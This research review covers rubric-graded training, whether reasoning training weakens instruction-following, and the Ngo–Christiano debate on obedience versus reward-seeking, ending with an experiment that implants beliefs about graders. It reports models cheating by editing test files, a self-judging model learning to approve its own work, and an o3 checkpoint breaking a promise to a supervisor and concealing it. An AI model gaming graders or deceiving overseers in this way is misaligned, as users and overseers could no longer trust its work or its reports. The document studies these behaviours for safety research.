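A rubric for the job-offer request could include the question "Does this advice help the reader decide?" If the judge graded accurately, the tidy answer would get 3/4 because it lacks substance, and the useful answer would get 3/4 because it is missing one bullet point. The useful answer would no longer score lower, but good advice would count no more than a bullet point. If only a perfect score earned a reward, neither answer would get one. If the judge mistook empty advice for good advice, the tidy answer would get 4/4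 and again score higher than the useful one.

Splitting a request into separate questions can reduce the effect of a judge's mistakes. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward equal to the fraction of criteria that the judge marks as met. The variance of a single yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 1/4. If the judge's errors are independent, the average of *K* verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4*K*), or 1/16 for four criteria. But averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. The paper notes that a longer checklist can't make up for a judge that routinely approves incomplete answers.

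In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the judge. Training on checklist scores from a separate AI judge raised IFEval results by up to 11.1 points, without using IFEval's programs as a reward. When a model served as its own judge with no safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, apparently because it learned to answer yes to almost every question about its own work. The researchers could detect this because IFEval's programs gave them the right answers, a check that a developer training a model on career advice would not have.

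Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, try to make rubrics cover more of what a user wants. Their experts label each criterion as explicit or implicit and as objective or subjective. In one example, a user who wants to improve their Spanish fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, so the experts first write down what they think the user wants.

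They also test each criterion on the AI judge by editing an answer so that the verdict should change, then checking whether it does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. They had to rewrite the criterion to specify poetic alliteration.

In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on their test, meeting every criterion on 40.4% of tasks. A typical task has about 20 criteria, so if failures were independent and all criteria equally hard, that result would correspond to meeting about 96% of individual criteria.

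### Whether reasoning training weakens obedience

When developers use RLVR to improve a model's reasoning in mathematics, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. Such a reward does not measure whether the model followed a user's instruction to write the solution in lower case or without commas.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested whether such training makes models worse at following instructions. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added constraints that a program checks. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, meeting all the constraints on 50.7% of problems.

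The researchers also trained several models themselves, because a ranking of finished models can't show what caused the failures. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B met all the constraints on 67 of the 420 problems. After it learned from another model's worked solutions, and then from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, it met them on only 32, while its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6 to 32.8. With reinforcement learning alone, it met them on 44, or 61 if it also earned a small reward for using the expected format.

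Most of the models became worse at following instructions, but often only slightly. After reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell by two problems out of 420. None of these models followed instructions reliably to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a well-trained assistant would decline.

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts distance between the instruction and the answer, making the instruction easier to overlook. When they repeated the constraint at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, its success rate in following constraints rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could follow many of the instructions it had been missing. However, its mathematical accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also found that reasoning tends to reduce a model's attention to constraints, but it found no meaningful relationship between the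 length of the reasoning and how well models followed constraints. Distance may therefore be only part of the explanation.

Senthil Kumar compared the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off, which separates the effect of reasoning during use from the effect of training. Reasoning lowered by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points the share of IFEval prompts on which the models met every constraint. Although these net changes were small, 10% to 20% of prompts switched between success and failure, with some changing in each direction. Reasoning helped the models meet constraints that need planning across the whole answer, such as counting, but made them worse at exact details such as punctuation. Three of the four models from another family, Hunyuan, did better overall with reasoning on, and the fourth was unchanged.

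Models follow instructions much less often in their reasoning than in their final answers. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 questions with instructions such as "use no commas", applied to either the reasoning or the answer. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in their reasoning and 57.3% of the time in their answers. No model ever complied with an instruction to reason in capital letters. A plausible explanation is that developers grade compliance in answers far more than in reasoning, though the study didn't test this. Fine-tuning one model on examples of reasoning that followed instructions raised its compliance rate in reasoning from 11% to 27%.

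There is good evidence that reasoning and following instructions need not conflict. The *Rufus-Air* recipe uses reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, then adds an instruction-following stage in which an AI judge grades responses using rubrics. That later stage raised the model's score on IFBench from 63.8 to 77.8 and on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, from 31.1 to 55.8. It also produced larger gains in a model already trained on reasoning than in one that wasn't. After all training, the model scored 88.3 on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 88.0 just after the reasoning stage.

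Pyatkin and colleagues likewise found that models which learned to reason while training on constraints were better at following unfamiliar ones. Training on reasoning alone seems to make models worse at following instructions, but developers can reverse this by grading instruction-following too. This is reassuring for instructions that someone can grade, but it is unclear whether models that learn to follow those will also follow instructions that no one can grade.

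### Whether the skill reaches ungraded demands

Ngo's argument implies that it will, as long as the instructions in training are varied enough. Pyatkin and colleagues found some support for this among constraints that a program can check. Models did better on unfamiliar types of constraint after training on a wider variety of them, and on prompts that combined several. Leaving all the constraints on upper and lower case out of training barely reduced performance on IFEval, though leaving out those on length or keywords reduced it more. Models also did worse when the numbers in training didn't overlap with those in the test, for instance when they were trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits below 20.

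Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They trained models only on constraints that a program could check, but chose the examples so that small differences in wording mattered. For example, an instruction to write under 200 words might have variants that allow up to 300 words, ask for between 150 and 250, or require more than 200. A 170-word answer satisfies the original and the first two variants but fails the last. The model learns from pairs of good and bad answers to such related instructions, so it can't succeed by writing one generally acceptable answer.

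They then tested the models on FollowBench, which includes demands about style and situation that need an AI judge. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met all the demands in 50.9% of cases. Afterward it met them in 55.4% or 57.5%, depending on which set of constraints it had trained on. A Llama model of similar size improved by about as much. But when the researchers simply paired answers that passed the checks with answers that failed, the Qwen model's score dropped to 46.2%. So training on checkable constraints can improve or weaken how well a model follows other kinds of demand, depending on the choice of examples.

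Training with rubrics also seems to improve performance on tests not used in training. Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and their rubrics, and it gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. Surge AI, which sells this kind of expert-written data and so has an interest in the result, also supplied the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a model trained on rubric scores performed the same as before or better on eight of nine kinds of IFEval constraint. A check with a different judge was inconclusive.

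Requirements graded by a judge are not especially hard for the strongest recent models. In Goldstein and colleagues' tests, frontier models scored close to full marks on requirements about content, and did less well on lists, tables and letter case. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, did worse as the number of requirements grew, and judged requirements lowered its performance more than program-checked ones did.

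These results are good evidence that models learn more than the particular checks in their reward. But the content requirements in those tests are mostly about what a response covers, such as how a sporting championship began, and a judge can check that by reading the text. Researchers would have to follow up with readers to find out whether advice on a job offer left them better able to decide, and none of these studies did that.

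## Obeying an instruction and earning a high rating for it

A model that learns something general from graded instructions could learn to do what the user asked or what the user would rate highly. In the comments under his 2021 essay, Ngo argued with Christiano about which is more likely. In the training Ngo described, developers give a large language model such as GPT-3 a written instruction from a person and reward the model if that person thinks it did the task successfully, though the person can be wrong.

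Suppose a tenant asks a model to explain a lease with an ambiguous clause. An obedient model explains the clause as well as it can and points out the ambiguity. A rating-driven model gives whichever answer this tenant will like best. It also points out the ambiguity if the tenant is a property lawyer who would notice a bluff, but if the tenant knows nothing about leases and dislikes hedging, the model picks one meaning and states it confidently.

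A model's motive, meaning what its behaviour depends on, may be to obey an instruction or to earn a high rating. Both motives lead to the same answer wherever the rater judges correctly, so a model's ordinary behaviour can't show which one it has. Both kinds of model change their answers when the request changes, but only the rating-driven one also does so when the rater's preferences change. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, had to change what models believed about their graders.

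### What a small difference in reward implies

Suppose people grade a model on 1,000 tasks. On 980 of them, they correctly give the answer the user wanted the full reward of 1.0. On the other 20, they mistakenly give the answer the user wanted 0.6 and give 1.0 to a worse answer that looks better.

| Tasks | Obedient policy | Rating-driven policy |
|---|---|---|
| 980 that raters judge correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 |
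| 20 that raters misjudge | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 0.992 | 1.0 |

The obedient policy's average is (980 × 1.0 + 20 × 0.6)/1,000 = 0.992. If training always produced the policy with the highest average reward, it would produce the rating-driven one, however small its lead. Christiano made the general argument that a model which followed instructions without regard to what training rewards would probably do significantly worse in training, though in this example the obedient policy does less than 1% worse.

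The share of misjudged tasks in the example is invented, but real graders make mistakes at broadly similar rates. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 program repairs from the training data of an open coding agent. All of them had passed their tests but differed from the reference repair. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, compared with 5.4% in a second dataset and 2.3% in a third. One wrong repair checked for the random numbers that the test used and looked up the answers in a table. However, a correct repair would have passed these tests too, so a model loses reward by being honest only if it can't find the correct repair. This makes these mistakes milder than the 20 in the example.

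The 0.008 difference in average reward is a poor guide to how strongly training changes the model. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) explains that a task has no effect if all its sampled answers get the same reward. Once the model reliably earns 1.0 on the 980 tasks, those tasks stop changing it, and any further updates come from the other 20.

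Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, two answers with rewards of 0.6 and 1.0 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if their rewards had been 0 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, only the sign of the difference between the rewards matters.

None of this happens if the model never produces the better-looking answer, because every sample then gets 0.6. Suppose it writes eight answers to each of the 20 tasks, and each answer has a 1% chance of being the better-looking kind. The chance that at least one appears in a single pass through the tasks is then 80%. If each answer's chance is 0.01% instead, the chance of seeing at least one falls to 1.6%.

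Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, demonstrated this dependence by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B initially produced it about 3.5% of the time and learned to do so reliably after some 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. When rewards gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn even behaviour that they almost never showed at first. Human raters often give partial credit too. If they rate each slightly more reassuring answer a little higher, they could lead a model step by step to answers it would never have given at the start. *SimHack* (2026) also cites several studies in which rare behaviour spread quickly once it appeared in training.

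Many training methods also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Clay and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as the average of r/*c* − D, where r is the reward, *c* is a constant, and D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. For a task with only two possible answers, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the better-looking answer by e^((1.0 − 0.6)/*c*), which is about 55 if *c* is 0.1. A model that starts by giving the better-looking answer 10% of the time ends up giving it 86% of the time. A starting rate of 1% rises to 36%, and a starting rate of 0.1% rises to only 5%. The same ratings can therefore leave a model mostly obedient or mostly rating-driven on these tasks, depending on how often it gave the better-looking answer at the start.

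Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, saw similar variation in practice. They used reinforcement learning to train eight models on puzzles that involved combining numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the file that checked the answer, and cheating earned the same reward as solving the puzzle. Two of the eight learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that hadn't cheated on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same loophole and reward. This time all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated more than 96% of the time in the final test.

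A model that gives the better-looking answer on all 20 tasks might be aiming at high ratings, or it might generally do as users ask and have picked up a few habits that raters like, such as ending with a confident summary. Either way, it would average 1.0. The difference would matter on new tasks, because trying to please the rater would affect all of them, while a habit would affect only the tasks that trigger it.

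### Which motive is easier to learn

If the reward doesn't determine whether a network learns to obey instructions or to seek reward, a lot depends on which motive it learns more readily. Ngo's argument for obedience is that a model reads its instructions but may never see its rewards. He compared this with evolution, which selected people for reproductive fitness without giving them a concept of fitness. A model might likewise have no concept of reward for most of its training. It would still need a concept of what people intend, and acting on that concept usually earns a high reward, so its goals would more naturally be about people's intentions.

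Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in how people labelled and evaluated their answers, and could essentially build simple models of the oversight process. This can happen without the model seeing a score. If raters prefer confident answers, each training update makes confident answers more likely. The model that He and colleagues trained adapted in this way, learning to assure its judge that it had followed all the instructions. But training can produce a habit like that even if the model has no representation of a judge. The example is therefore good evidence that training fits behaviour to a grader's mistakes, but weaker evidence that models come to aim at high ratings.

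Ngo also expected that, early in training, a model would have little information about what its overseer knew, or even about whether it had one. This was reasonable in 2021 but has not held up well, because developers now begin reinforcement learning with models already trained on a great deal of text about how it works. Højmark and colleagues cite early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that produced speculation about what a grader would check.

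Ngo also argued that for most of its training, a model is not very good at fooling people, so its attempts tend to fail and doing the task is the best way to get a high rating. In the 1,000-task example, a weak model couldn't yet write the better-looking answers to the 20 misjudged tasks, so it would gain nothing by aiming at ratings. Ngo hoped that the model's core motivation would still be closer to obedience when it became able to write them. He conceded that a model that can fool people gets higher ratings by aiming for appearances, and that this weakens his argument.

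Whether the argument holds depends on how easily later training can change a motive that has already formed. Ngo doubted that developers would do enough training on long, realistic tasks to reshape motives much. Christiano thought very little data might be enough if the model already knew the relevant facts about the world and training only had to select a different motive.

Recent experiments fit Christiano's view better, at least on behaviour. The 1.2% of examples that made such a difference in the study by Khalifa and colleagues was fewer than 200 cases of cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to have a particular character, then using reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where it could cheat. The character training did not prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not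 intend. But the researchers chose these tasks for their loopholes, so the pressure to cheat was probably stronger than in ordinary training. A model can also start cheating on code without changing how it treats a request for advice.

The two also disagreed about which motive is better defined. Ngo thought that a wide range of instructions would be enough to specify what following them means. Christiano found "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly if asked" more definite than "follow the spirit of the instructions", since in principle you could ask the instruction-giver. His point holds for someone trying to write the goal down, but it is less clear that a network learns goals more readily when they are easy to write down. People routinely understand the spirit of a request that they would struggle to define.

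Christiano gave a more mechanical reason in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), which applies the same distinction to answering questions. Suppose developers train an AI to make money and to answer questions about the world, but the training questions are all ones that people can answer reliably. The developers want the AI to follow what Christiano calls the intended policy, which is to report what it knows. If the AI bought a stock because it had worked out that executives had been in talks for the past month and that a merger was likely, it would mention the talks. An AI following the instrumental policy would instead give whatever answer gets the best training score, for instance by predicting what a person would have answered. It would do badly on any question that no person could have answered.

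Training might favor the instrumental policy for two reasons. First, people make predictable errors in the training answers, which play the same role as the 20 misjudged tasks, so a policy that reproduces the errors scores better than one that corrects them. Second, the AI may also need to predict people for its main job, and it could then reuse that ability to answer questions. Reporting its own knowledge might require a new mechanism for translating that knowledge into words.

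In a comment, Christiano suggested removing the first advantage by penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another. In the 1,000-task example, this would mean leaving out the 20 misjudged tasks, and both policies would average 1.0. But someone would have to identify those tasks, which are the ones raters get wrong. Christiano thought the proposal still had many problems. Even if it worked perfectly, the two policies would only tie, and training could still favour the instrumental one because reusing an existing ability is easy.

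He thought models might end up pursuing ratings, but that they might instead acquire unrelated values that arise naturally in learning, or some mixture of the two. He considered both outcomes bad. When arguing with pessimists, he put the chance of getting a good motive at no less than 25% or 50% if people really try, and when arguing with optimists, he put it at no more than 50% or 75%.

### Cheap feedback and costly evaluation

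Ngo was also optimistic because developers can judge a finished system with evaluations that cost far more than the ratings used in training, both before release and while people are using it. A forum user in the discussion, jon crescent, suggested that such an evaluation could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one piece of training feedback. If a training rating costs five cents, that allows $50 to $500 per evaluation. Ngo added that people can also track a system's effects over long periods and withdraw it if they find it is doing harm.

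With that much money, a developer could have specialists check the 20 misjudged answers, or wait a year to see how the advice worked out. Ngo argued that few motives would lead a model to do well on both the cheap ratings and such different evaluations. Obedience is one, and seeking high ratings could be another, but only in a specific form that extended to evaluators who were not part of the model's training. The more the evaluations differ from the training, the fewer bad motives would lead a model to do well on both.

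Christiano replied that developers would choose training methods by their results on the costly evaluations, which are by definition their best estimate of whether a system does what they want. They could also gather records of past failures, or train a model to predict the costly evaluations and use its predictions as cheap feedback. The reward models in RLHF already work this way, predicting human judgements that would cost much more to collect each time. Christiano thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans.

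Ngo considered selection by long-term results very weak because it is so slow. He thought most of what people optimise comes from deliberate design and from trial and error over days or weeks. His argument seems right for evaluations that take a year. A developer who uses one to choose among ten training methods makes one choice a year, while a training run can draw on millions of scores. The argument is less convincing for an evaluation whose result a model can learn to predict, because the developer can then use the prediction as often as any other score. The predictor's mistakes would then create the same problem as the 20 misjudged tasks.

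Christiano's more basic objection was that feedback that takes little effort and evaluation that takes a lot differ only in degree, while what people really want is a different kind of thing, which they can't define cleanly. He asked Ngo to imagine that training uses people's ratings of an AI's work after a week, evaluation uses their ratings after a year, and they really care about how they would rate it after a century. He thought this case was much better than the real one, but he still saw a significant chance that a system would satisfy people at one year without doing so indefinitely.

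In reply, Ngo proposed a lower standard. A system that people mainly use for individual tasks would have to be badly misaligned to carry out a systematic plan to deceive them, so the question is whether it could go wrong enough to cause a disaster. That may be the most important safety question, but it doesn't help the decoupling claim much, since a model could be quite safe in this sense and still give the restaurant owner a plan that mostly just sounds good.

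### Longer tasks and unmeasured goals

Reinforcement learning may well teach models to handle tasks longer than any they practised. Christiano noted that if training covers tasks lasting from one second to one month, it already spans about six powers of ten, and extending it to two years adds little more than one. He listed several ways a model might handle the longer tasks. A model that predicts events well over short periods could chain its predictions together to cover longer ones. One that has learned to plan hours in terms of minutes, and weeks in terms of days, could plan years in terms of months. For a 100-day task, a model could spend the first day acquiring money and influence, then follow whatever plan it already has for 99 days.

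A model can get better at achieving distant results without changing what it is trying to achieve. Suppose developers train an AI investment adviser to maximise how satisfied clients report being after a week. If its skills extend to two years, it may become good at keeping clients satisfied for two years, but that improvement would not by itself make it aim for sound investments. Christiano therefore thought it completely unclear whether being able to generalise to longer tasks implies being able to generalise from what can be measured to what can't.

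This undercuts part of Ngo's argument that a model facing a ten-year task would fall back on a general motivation to follow instructions. Christiano agreed that the long task would be unfamiliar, but said it would be equally unfamiliar to a model motivated to obey and a model motivated to get high ratings. A model could approach a ten-year plan by trying to do what was asked or by trying to look good at each annual review. Ngo pointed out that good goals are as closely related to the short training tasks as bad ones are, so the resemblance between long-term and short-term goals doesn't support Christiano's argument either. By then they agreed that the core question was whether a model would carry over from training the aim of obeying instructions or the aim of getting high scores.

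Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by training on long-term results, for example by rewarding business advice only if the business survives. That would bring the training signal closer to what the owner wants, but it is also dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that enough training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods will select for misaligned agents, because money and power help with almost any long-term result. Hubinger had earlier put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%.

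### What would change their minds

Christiano was pessimistic partly because a model that pursues ratings and one that obeys can both look good over long periods, so developers can't tell which training methods produce obedience just by watching the results. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), he proposed solving this by using questions that the experimenters can check but the people supervising the training can't.

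The experiment starts with a model that has learned to predict English and French text. Developers train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They reward correct answers about grammar and the meanings of words, which they can look up. They can't judge tone, but they can penalise answers about it that are obviously irrelevant. The model must either say what it knows about tone or bluff convincingly. Bilingual speakers then check its answers. Because bad answers about tone might only mean that those questions are harder, Christiano suggested also comparing models that had been supervised on a subject with models that had not.

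Christiano thought that if the models learned to bluff, this would be a real challenge to the most optimistic views and would convince some machine-learning researchers. If they answered honestly, he thought pessimists should eventually worry less. His own main remaining reason for pessimism about generalisation would then be the instrumental policy, which he expected to become a severe problem only in later systems. He put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50%.

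He was wary of reading too much into a success with French, because the pretraining text already contains many honest answers about French and few convincing bluffs. A better test might use a model that plays the video game StarCraft but has never read anything about it. He was equally sceptical of people who accepted that current models fail such tests but expected future models to pass just because they are smarter.

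Ngo did not name an experiment that would change his mind. He described his intuitions as very fuzzy, said he wouldn't be surprised if they were wrong, and had no strong opinion on how likely models were to learn to seek high ratings. He wanted a better account of what makes one generalisation more natural than another, since both sides were relying on that idea and neither had explained it. His reasons for expecting obedience can be tested without such an account. They would be much weaker if models took account of their graders from early in training, or if a small amount of further training could turn an obedient model into one that seeks high ratings.

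## An experiment on whether models side with the user or the grader

The dispute between Ngo and Christiano is about whether a model's behaviour depends on what the user wants or on what a grader would reward. In 2021 nobody had a good way to measure this. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment that tries to measure it. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model conditions its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards. The grader might score the model in training, test it before release or monitor it in use.

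### Why simpler tests fail

Obedient and reward-seeking models behave alike wherever the grader judges correctly. More varied training tasks don't separate them, because a reward-seeker that predicts each grader correctly still gets full marks. A test of obedience can also fail to separate them, because a reward-seeker that recognises the test will obey in order to pass.

Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is sometimes very explicit. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved near the end of a training run) reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. When the reasoning is long and considers many possibilities, it is often unclear which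 one led to the answer.

The easiest experiment is to state in the prompt that graders prefer one style of code and users another, then swap the preferences and see whether the code changes. Højmark and colleagues tried this. The method worked on models explicitly told to favour a particular party, and it showed that both early and late checkpoints of o3 favoured the grader. Which checkpoint did so more strongly depended on where the preferences appeared. When they were in the user's message, the early checkpoint favoured graders over users by 56 percentage points and the late one by 69. When they were in the operator's instructions, the early checkpoint favoured graders more.

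GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, gave even less stable results. With the preferences in the user's message, it favoured the grader over one rival party by 19 points and over another by 40. When the researchers added a short line hinting that the task was a test, the model slightly favoured the rival in both cases. In one run it raised the possibility that the stated preference was a trap.

The researchers argue against this method partly because its results contradicted their expectation that reward-seeking grows during training. A sceptic could object that they kept the method that gave the answer they expected. The instability of GPT-5.5's results is a better reason to doubt the method, because one line of text is unlikely to have reversed the model's motive.

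### Changing what a model believes

The researchers instead changed the models' beliefs by training. In synthetic document fine-tuning, an AI writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that all treat some claim as true. The model is then trained to predict their text, as in pretraining, and tends to absorb the claim as fact. The test prompt therefore doesn't need to mention graders.

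Most of the claims were about programming style. One choice was between two equally correct ways to build a list in Python, a for-loop, which adds items one at a time, and a list comprehension, which does the same in a single line. The other two were between single and double quotation marks, and between code that handles errors gracefully and code that stops immediately.

In a first attempt, the researchers used documents that described only one party's preference. They took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a fictional European law that favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it used comprehensions. An obedient model could similarly infer that users want whatever graders reward, so the researchers could not determine its motive from a change in the code it wrote.

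They therefore set two parties against each other and fine-tuned two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and the other learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. In a shorter account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the grader gap for a feature *f* as

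grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the other party doesn't − rate of *f* when the other party prefers *f* and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both rates and cancel out in the gap.

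A rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, however strongly the model favours the grader. The researchers therefore converted each rate *R* to its log-odds, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before averaging over tasks. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about one unit, and so is a rise from 90% to 96%.

The rival party was sometimes users, sometimes OpenAI's leadership and sometimes the fictional European law, which served as a control because models have little reason to care about it. Each party in a pair got 4,600 documents of similar total length. These described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, so a model couldn't produce the result by imitating them.

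### Models with known loyalties

To check that the grader gap measures what it should, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified all three. For example, on comprehensions, the version trained to please graders favored graders over users by 81 points.

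On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to the model, because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards graders before any of this training, and the user-pleasing version had learned its loyalty least well. When asked directly, it named users as the party it served on 82% of questions, while the other two versions named their own party on 99% and 94%. Its training still moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks, which suggests that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its size in any one model. The documents for one party might also be more convincing than those for another, which would shift every measurement in the same direction but couldn't easily explain a change between two versions of a model.

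Two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table shows the grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Rival party | Unmodified | After learning to cheat |
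|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of all three | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 | 15 |

The increase in gpt-oss-120b is good evidence that learning to cheat made it more responsive to graders in general, since the documents did not mention test files and a mere habit of editing test files would not explain a change in how the model builds lists. The increase also supports Christiano's view that further training can change a model's motive.

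The effect on Kimi K2.5 was much weaker. This fits Redwood's separate impression that Kimi had absorbed the cheating less deeply. But it could also be because the documents were all about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which a Chinese company's model may not connect with its own training. On one of the four sets of tasks, Kimi's gaps were too uncertain to interpret, partly because it almost never used one of the styles the researchers were counting.

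### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that improved o3's abilities, before OpenAI gave the model any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets placed a small programming task inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

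Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour against each rival party grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among the other parties changed much less. If training had only made o3 better at absorbing documents and acting on them, those gaps should have grown too.

The increase varied a lot between tasks. It was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise. On ordinary multi-step programming exercises the evidence was weak, with probabilities between about 60% and 81% that the gap had grown at all. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between graders and users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why. These tasks may prompt less thought about graders, or the models may have remembered the documents less often while doing them.

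Memory is also the hardest rival explanation to rule out. In the fifth of runs with the longest reasoning on the ten dilemma tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned something from the documents about 11% of the time and the early one about 1%. The researchers repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. But this left very few runs to compare, because no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs qualified on any of the tasks, and on several none did.

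When o3's reasoning mentioned the documents, it nearly always included the grader's preference and rarely the other party's. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled that graders rewarded single quotation marks, but not that OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones, and it used single ones. I don't think a run like this shows a model choosing the grader over its developer, because its reasoning never mentioned the developer's wishes. The models could usually state both preferences when asked, and those with known loyalties remembered their own party's wishes best, so what a model recalls may indicate what it cares about. Still, part of the grader gap may reflect whose wishes the models recall first.

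### Breaking a promise

Few users care much about quotation marks, so Højmark and colleagues ran a second experiment, this time on honesty. Its documents described situations where a rule prevents an AI from finishing its task. In one version, graders rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other version reversed these preferences.

In the test, the model needs a particular editing tool to finish a coding task. To get the necessary access rights, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

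| Checkpoint | Believes graders reward completion | Believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its word. It made the promise, broke it by using the tool, and did not tell the user. Here the model clearly weighed the two parties against each other, although the researchers chose this transcript for its clarity.

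The late checkpoint of o3 broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the figure of 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. Learning that graders reward completion changed the rate little, while learning that they reward honesty nearly stopped the lying. In the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents lowered the rate substantially. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both checkpoints more honest, regardless of what graders reward. That would affect the individual percentages, but it doesn't easily explain why the difference between the two versions was so much larger in the late checkpoint.

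A second test, in which a model faces penalties unless it falsifies safety records, showed the same pattern, with a small gap in the early checkpoint and a large one in the late checkpoint. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuned copy. In an earlier check on a smaller model, the results of five repetitions of one style experiment differed by at most 6 points, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

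These results count against one of Ngo's reasons for optimism, that a model might go through most of its training with little notion of a grader. They count less against his idea that something closer to obedience develops first, since the early checkpoint was much less sensitive to graders. But if it did develop first, further reinforcement learning seems to have weakened it, at least in this one training run.

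### Doubts about the documents

The experiment draws conclusions about the original models from measurements of copies trained on thousands of false documents. A follow-up post by members of the team, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, describes how this can go wrong. They tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that a high score on a test would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge, to see whether it would do badly on purpose. It sometimes did badly, but because it believed that the knowledge had already been removed and that it was no longer capable of doing well.

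A model might also realise that the documents are fake. The researchers used other AI models to search about 80,000 runs for signs of this and read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one run in which a model wondered whether what it had learned about graders was a red herring. This is reassuring, but the search can't find doubts that a model never wrote down.

Implanted beliefs may also be weaker than real ones. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not keep the model from becoming more broadly misaligned when it learned to hack. If the implanted beliefs about graders were similarly weak, real knowledge of a grader would probably affect o3 more than the experiments suggest.

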